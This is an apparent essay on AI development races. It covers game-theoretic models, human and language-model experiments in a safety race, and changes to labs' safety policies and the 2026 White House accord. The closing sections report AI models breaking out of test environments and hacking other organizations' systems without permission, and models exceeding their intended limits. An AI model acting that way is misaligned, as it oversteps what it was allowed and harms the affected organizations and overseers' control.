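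Unsafe behaviour nevertheless tends to spread until *p* reaches about 78%. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it 1.5 times as fast, for a total of 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*). These totals are equal when *p* is about 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, because teams there end up being unsafe although they would all prefer a safe race.

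Adding teams makes the dilemma zone larger, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. If we extend the same comparison to five teams, the top of the zone rises from 78% to about 94%.

A larger group is also more likely to contain a careless developer. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. This argument applies even if no one responds to competition, as long as developers vary in how careful they are. But a careless developer adds risk only if it can win the race or cause a disaster without winning. If it is far behind a careful leader, and only the first powerful AI is dangerous, its carelessness doesn't matter.

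### How close the rivals are

Five developers might be nearly level, or one might be far ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the closest races are the most dangerous, because the leader takes fewer safety precautions as its lead shrinks, and none when its lead is zero.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a more complicated answer in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states decide whether to use a new technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if the states are very hostile and the trailing state isn't far behind, it cuts corners because that is its best chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In *Falling Behind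 Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which gives this second pattern a little experimental support.

American limits on China's access to chips could therefore leave Chinese developers so far behind that taking risks would no longer help them, or just far enough behind to make a gamble attractive. We can't tell which from the model alone, because the answer depends on how hostile the two governments are and how much a gamble could gain.

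In this model, safety research that makes the riskiest version of a technology somewhat safer can also lead states that had avoided that version to start using it, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include this effect because its teams choose their level of safety directly.

### Two answers about a third competitor

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

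When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would still suffer in any catastrophe if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

When there are fewer firms than this critical number, giving each one more resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of those resources on safety. Once there are more firms than that, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

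One of the three economists had reached a very different conclusion a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two rivals are more dangerous than one developer, but that adding more rivals after that makes the race safer. In his model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their AI, and the least restricted AI determines the risk for everyone. His numerical example gives

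risk = 1 ÷ (1 + *n*² × (1 + *π*/*n*) ÷ ((*n* − 1) × *απ*))

where *π* is the value of winning compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and *α* measures how much a small advantage improves a developer's chance of winning. With *π* = 0.1 and *α* = 30, the risk is 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

The risk falls because a slightly more powerful AI is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while a catastrophe harms its developer about as much in either case. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with *e* = 1, by contrast, a disaster leaves a team no worse off if it was going to lose anyway.

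Polborn's figures, however, describe only the safest of several possible outcomes. If every developer expects the others to be as reckless as possible, each has a reason to be reckless too. Developers also match the most reckless among them, because tighter restrictions would lower their own chance of winning without making the world safer. If one of five developers values winning twice as much as in the example, so that *π* = 0.2, the risk is 48%, which is higher than with the original two. More developers make the race safer only if the newcomers aren't much more reckless than those already in it, which is close to the worry about one careless team.

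Adding a second developer therefore reduces safety in both Polborn's 2025 model and Armstrong's, but the models give different results for adding a third. The effect of more developers seems to depend on whether they bring their own resources, how reckless they are, and whether the losers of the race care about avoiding a disaster.

Changing the number of serious competitors may also be hard. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018), only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race that requires investment. If a government tried to increase the number of developers, the weaker ones might drop out.

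### When safety pays

Armstrong and colleagues get such high risks partly because they assume that the winner takes most of the prize, a disaster harms everyone equally, and more safety always means less speed. Changing any of these three assumptions can affect the risk more than changing the number of teams. Their teams also choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that this leaves out whether rivals can see one another stop and can coordinate over time.

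*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. This reduces the difference between winning and losing, so it has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If firms pledge 80% of the prize and value donated money half as much as money they keep, an enmity of 1 effectively falls to 1/3. In the earlier example with *μ* = 1 and public capabilities, the risk drops from 67% to 30% with two teams and from 83% to 54% with five, so five teams that share would be safer than two that don't. But the winner would have to keep its promise, and by then it might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

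Customers could reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety by preferring safer products. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if this preference makes up for half the speed a developer loses by taking precautions, the leader can maintain safety of 2*D*/*e* instead of *D*/*e*. If it makes up for all of the lost speed, no developer has a reason to reduce precautions, and the number of competitors no longer affects safety.

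Han and colleagues similarly assume that customers won't use a product they find out is unsafe. In one of their examples, a safe team and an unsafe team compete for sales worth 4 in each round, and precautions cost 1. If customers never discover the problem, the unsafe team earns 2.4 and the safe team 0.6. If they discover it half the time, the safe team earns more, with 1.8 against 1.2.

Customers can restrain developers only if sales matter compared with the final prize. If the prize is 10,000, it is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds, and the teams hardly consider what they earn from customers. Over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01 per round, so the teams' choices depend almost entirely on sales. Customers can therefore restrain a company much better if it expects to live on ordinary sales for decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, than if it expects to win everything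 within a few years, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Customers also have to be able to recognise an unsafe product, which people can't do in Christiano's stories.

Developers may not become more cautious just because a disaster would be worse for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a shared catastrophe doesn't deter the players, however large it is. Liability works differently because the developer that causes the harm pays more than the others.

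Suppose a developer that causes a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model must pay a penalty as large as the prize, and *e* = 1. Winning with safety below 0.5 then has a negative expected value, so no runner-up will go below that level, and a leader ahead by *D* can choose safety of 0.5 + *D* (up to 1) and still win. In the example with *μ* = 1 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster falls to 21% with two teams and 34% with five. More teams still increase the risk, but five teams that face the penalty are much safer than two that don't.

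The penalty works only if somebody can collect it. A very large disaster could bankrupt the developer before it had paid for all the damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction. For the worst risks, the law would therefore have to penalize dangerous conduct or smaller accidents before a disaster happened.

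## Racing, pausing and falling behind

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. A developer might therefore hold back because it expects that racing would lead the others to race too. Three recent models give different results on whether developers would hold back.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is below the firms' maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) may grow as the firm gets further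 above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. (Several heads of American AI companies endorsed pacing in September 2026.) A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by departing from it. Starting level at the threshold, the firms have these equilibria:

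- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they can race but can't keep pacing.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, they can do either.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose that *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If both firms race, their capabilities grow faster by 0.5 than if both pace, and their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms are better off if both race, so they have no reason to cooperate. If one firm's rival will race regardless, the firm would give up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth by pacing, so it keeps racing unless the hazard is above 1.

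In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms face a hazard equivalent to a constant 0.9. On the model's scale, a firm's future profits are worth 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone.

The threat of a race can keep two firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either starts racing, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

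If the frontier starts far above the threshold, the firms would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they race forever. Cooperation can also be unsafe, because under some conditions the firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. A cheating firm can then build a lead before its rival responds, and keep it in the race that follows. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it survives a delay of only up to about 0.09. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, because a firm wouldn't benefit from racing even if it went undetected. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing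 to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

The model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous exceeding it would be. Real developers disagree about this, and one that believed the hazard was below the lower cutoff would see no reason to pace. But the model also assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and firms that also cared about the public would find restraint easier.

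### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the reasons labs race and estimates the size of each. The model follows three labs from the point when AI automates machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a constant share of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety and the rest for customers. If the labs use 50% for capability research, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hoped to gain.

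Going more slowly gives safety research more time. Gan calculates how much safer one more month must make the world before a lab accepts the delay. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over the whole period. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and Gan counts a fall of 0.01 as 1%. A rule that bound all the labs would accept another month if it cut the hazard by 0.25%. A racing lab demands a cut of about 8.3%, which has three parts:

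- Impatience accounts for 0.25%, because a later reward is worth less.
- Harm to others accounts for 0.50%, because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two.
- The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5%. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the disregard for harm to others, or both. The 37-month figure comes from applying the model's formula to the research share in the same row.

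| | Hazard cut needed for one more month | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs that count all the harm | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the disregard for others reinforce each other. A lab that counted all the harm would still demand 2.5% because of the contest, and ignoring two thirds of the harm triples this to 7.5%. The contest's share of the extra risk therefore depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the disregard for others. Removing it first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second eliminates 39%, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures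 are 69%, 20% and 44%.

None of this measures how real labs behave. Gan assumes that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they do. The 7.5% is the part that impatience and harm to others don't explain. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, spending half is not an equilibrium at any contest strength.

In this model, restraint by one lab lowers the risk only modestly. If one lab alone adopted the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one from binding every lab. The restrained lab would also gain by speeding up again. Making every lab spend 25% on safety would lower the risk only to about 54%, because the labs would race faster. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which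 sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

In the model, the labs would slow to the common pace by themselves if they published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each lab's research would make all the labs' systems more dangerous, including its own. Gan notes that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that what they release also reaches foreign rivals. The model includes only the danger from misalignment, not what criminals might do with the published findings.

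### Moving first at an expected loss

The race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has reached its last step, when either of two sides could deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *p* the AGI works safely and is worth *V* to whoever deployed it first, while the other side gets nothing. Otherwise, a disaster costs each side *D*. The expected results are

first mover: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

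other side: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The disaster term is the same whether a side goes first or second, so it cancels out when the side compares the two. Going first is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, but its expected payoff is positive only if *pV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *p*)*D*. The paper calls the range where only the first condition holds the "suicide region", because each side would rather deploy than be second even though both expect a loss.

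For example, let *p* = 0.5, *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and *V* = 80. The first mover expects −20 and the other side −50. If the disaster is ten times as bad, they expect −470 and −500. Going first is still better by 30, so the size of the disaster doesn't deter either side from going first.

The prospect of a worse disaster can even give a side more reason to reach AGI first. Suppose each side thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Each then believes that letting the rival go first adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, which raises its expected loss by 10 when *D* is 100 and by 100 when *D* is 1,000.

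The calculation assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get zero, which is better than −20. In the suicide region, a side that trusts its rival to wait should therefore wait as well, and a larger *D* widens the range in which this is true. This is much like Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where firms can either race or pace. The paper acknowledges a RAND model in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. It answers that its own race is already under way, with the rival's acceleration as the default. That may be a fair description of two governments that have given up on an agreement, but it assumes a large part of the conclusion. (The model also leaves out the option of attacking the rival's project.)

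The paper proposes sharing the prize. In the example with *D* = 100, the second side would need about 45% of it to remove the pressure to deploy too early. The paper also proposes a deposit that the first mover loses if it deploys without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss in a global catastrophe. A deposit that large is impossible, according to the paper, but a smaller one would still help.

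The models' conclusions about restraint differ largely because of what each allows to happen after someone breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms go on competing, so a cheat has future profits to lose. Gan's labs choose one speed for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival. In *Strategic Preemption*, the winner takes everything and the loser has no way to retaliate. Inspections help Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond to cheating quickly, but in *Strategic Preemption* they might show a trailing side that its rival is about to win, and so prompt it to deploy an unsafe system first. Restraint therefore looks much more stable if being ahead brings ordinary profits than if it brings a decisive strategic advantage.

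### People in a two-company race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired strangers online, with each playing a company. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned small payments, the same as in Han and colleagues' example. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6.

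The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk *m* multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. The researchers set *m* at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

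Consider players who are either always safe or always unsafe. Over nine rounds, a player can expect these totals:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − *m*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6 × (1 − *m*) | (1 − *m*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68 × (1 − *m*) |

If both players are safe, one gains by switching to unsafe when 121.6 × (1 − *m*) is more than 59, which is true when *m* is below about 0.515. If both are unsafe, one gains by switching to safe when 5.4 is more than 68 × (1 − *m*), which is true when *m* is above about 0.921. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be unsafe when *m* is below 0.515, and for both to be safe when it is above 0.921. Between these values, such as at 0.6 or 0.9, both outcomes are equilibria, and two players could settle into either.

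This result changes when players can copy their rival's last move. Always being safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a single unsafe move against an always-safe rival is enough to win by half a step and adds only a ninth of the maximum risk in a nine-round race. At the 90% risk level, the only equilibrium strategy among the four considered is to start safe and then copy the rival. As with Fudenberg and Koh's firms, restraint lasts only if each player is ready to abandon it when the other does.

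After the first round, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. People's choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how safely they played. Many players took the risk at 60% and 90% even though two players who were always safe would have expected 59 units each, compared with 27 at 60% and 7 at 90% if both were always unsafe.

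The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had been unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe if both players had been safe in the previous round, but this result was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though that could be due to chance. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and neither pattern shows what caused a player's choice.

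### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the same race and compared them with the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. The people averaged 56%. None of these models was among the very best by late 2026.

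Players with similar averages can behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next one, whereas for people this was by far the most useful predictor. People also varied more. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 in only two.

The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small GPT models. With three, four and five companies respectively, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model showed a clear trend. Adding companies also changed the payments and made the prompts longer, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

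Falling behind did seem to make GPT-5-nano less safe in these larger races. It made unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when its prompt described the company's boss as fond of risk, it made them 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe moves are what put a company in front, so a habitually unsafe player will often be the leader.

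Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Among the models tested with a full range of boss descriptions, changing the description from the most cautious boss to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If AI agents that make decisions for companies behave similarly, their caution will depend heavily on what their deployers tell them.

The models may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a full comprehension test for only one model, the small and older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do far better. Still, a series of sensible-looking moves doesn't prove that a model has a strategy.

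### From games to companies

Neither experiment includes the shared catastrophe that the three theoretical models are about. In the game, a setback hurts only a winner who took risks, so falling behind protects players from their own recklessness. The people were competing for a few pounds, had two minutes for each choice, and couldn't negotiate or ask a regulator to step in. An AI company has employees who may object, customers who may leave and a reputation to lose. We therefore can't use the 56% to estimate how often a real company would cut corners.

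The games are more useful for checking whether the behaviour a theory describes can occur. Players tended to follow a rival's risky moves, and they often missed a safe outcome that would have paid both of them more. Company leaders might do better, because they have far more at stake and more ways to reach an agreement. In an experiment closer to the real problem, a setback would harm every player, and the players could talk to each other. The experiment could also vary how long players wait to see each other's moves, which would test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction about hidden capabilities.

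## Signs of competition in developers' safety practice

AI companies publish rules for handling dangerous models, so outsiders can check whether those rules have weakened as rivals caught up. Several of the rules did weaken in 2025 and 2026. But a weaker rule counts as competitive erosion only if the developer weakened it for fear of falling behind. Even a developer with no rivals might drop a precaution because it costs too much, the government no longer wants it, or the developer has come to think it useless.

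### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide what protections a dangerous model needs. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the rival's release had changed the risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 has a looser provision, under which the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

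Such clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If criminals can get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's protections prevent less harm than before. This argument is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for misalignment, because a rival's uncontrolled AI doesn't make OpenAI's own AI any safer to release.

The clause also gives the least careful developer a lot of influence. If every company had such a clause, a single careless release could allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above that level. A careless release becomes more likely as the number of developers grows.

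Competition explains why the clause exists, since it would make no sense for a company without rivals. The clause doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed anything. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so an announcement would be much better evidence that it had done so than the clause is.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, made a stronger promise than the current one. It stated that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

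Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations in the July 2026 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic justifies easing its safety restrictions by citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.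 Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This is the best-documented case of competition eroding a safety commitment at a frontier developer, but Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before the promise had required it to pause. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

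Changed beliefs explain part of the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the product of more than two years' experience with the old one. The company had decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and that it couldn't say far in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. But it could have replaced the lists with a general standard and still promised to pause until it met that standard. It makes that promise only if it is well ahead of its competitors, and doubts about fixed lists don't explain that condition.

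Politics is harder to separate from competition here, because a law that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of pausing. The lack of regulation and the presence of rivals are therefore parts of the same explanation. Money is another possible explanation. A pause would lose Anthropic revenue even if it had no competitors, and citing pressure from rivals is more flattering than admitting a financial motive. The company's published reasoning doesn't rule this out.

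Outside reactions were mixed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that newspaper accounts blaming competitive pressure for the decision were oversimplified but not wrong. He reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. This loss of trust could do more damage than the loss of the commitment itself, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race or hold back at intermediate levels of danger depends on what they expect their rivals to do.

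### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Anthropic keeps two firm commitments to delay, set out in an appendix on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
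- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when two developers are level and one of them is careless, because the careful one isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the risk is greatest in this situation. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the company to decide at the time.

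In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expects. OpenAI's best model was then three points behind on Artificial Analysis' index, so Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else was close.

A third commitment works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy with similar resources, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Competition could therefore strengthen safety, at least where safeguards require few resources.

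### Smaller changes to testing and reporting

The revisions described here are the ones that most clearly reduced what Anthropic had promised. The history at the end of its policy also records many smaller ones.

| Date | Change | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments after up to six months of accumulated improvements, instead of three | Frequent testing left less time for thorough testing |
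| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Main security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees who could steal a model add little to the risks in question |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely |

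Anthropic did not mention rivals in any of these reasons. The May 2025 change is the most suspicious, because it came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Pressure to meet the release date would explain the timing, but companies also tend to clarify rules they are about to apply. Other revisions made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 a trust meant to hold the company to its mission has had to approve outside reviewers, and since July the company has had to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report.

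The evidence on testing time comes mostly from journalists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had begun giving some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both accounts could be true. GPT-4 had no close rival before its release in 2023, so the comparison fits the competitive explanation, but OpenAI's testing methods and its experience with such models changed over the same two years. The number of days of testing is also a poor measure once machines run most of the tests. However, one person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, and faster computers don't help much if testers need time to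 think of the right question.

Safety reports also fell behind model releases. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Google said the release was experimental and published a report some weeks later. A delay like this saves staff time and helps a company keep up with competitors, and it is unclear from Google's explanation which mattered more.

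A more serious case emerged in September 2026. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have done so because they feared delay or because they sincerely believed the warnings were wrong.

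All this evidence is biased against companies that make strong, public commitments. Anthropic's retreat is easy to document because Anthropic had made an unusually strong promise and keeps a public record of its revisions. A company that never promised to pause has no such promise to break, so its safety practice may look more stable than it is.

### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

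If competition is what stops companies from slowing down, we would expect each to welcome a slowdown that bound everyone but refuse to slow down alone. However, a company gives up little by supporting a common slowdown until somebody proposes a binding one. Critics such as Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A leading company might favour limits because they would preserve its lead.

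If Congress offered a rule that slowed the leading companies while letting smaller ones catch up, a leader worried mainly about catastrophe should accept it, while one worried about its position should object. On the day the White House hosted the companies to sign a safety accord, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, as Basu describes. The same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay wouldn't leave it without money to compete.

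### What the White House accord requires

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

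1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
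4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the other three.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they acknowledged that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties, lets each company choose its own speed, and doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. Amodei called it only "a start".

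A shared standard could still reduce how much competition erodes safety, because if all six companies pay for auditors, none falls behind the others by doing so. That helps only if each company can see that the rest are complying, which is difficult when audits stay private. No Chinese developer signed. Gan adds that the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, which could make it harder for rivals to agree on safety.

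Politics and recent accidents explain the accord better than competition does. Trump has resisted new AI rules and wants American dominance of the technology, which would be enough reason to omit a speed limit even if the companies had wanted one. The accord's wording on hacking followed a series of embarrassing incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models exceeded their intended limits.

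### Outside assessors and the Paris Call

Some developers have since given outsiders more access than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto publication. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

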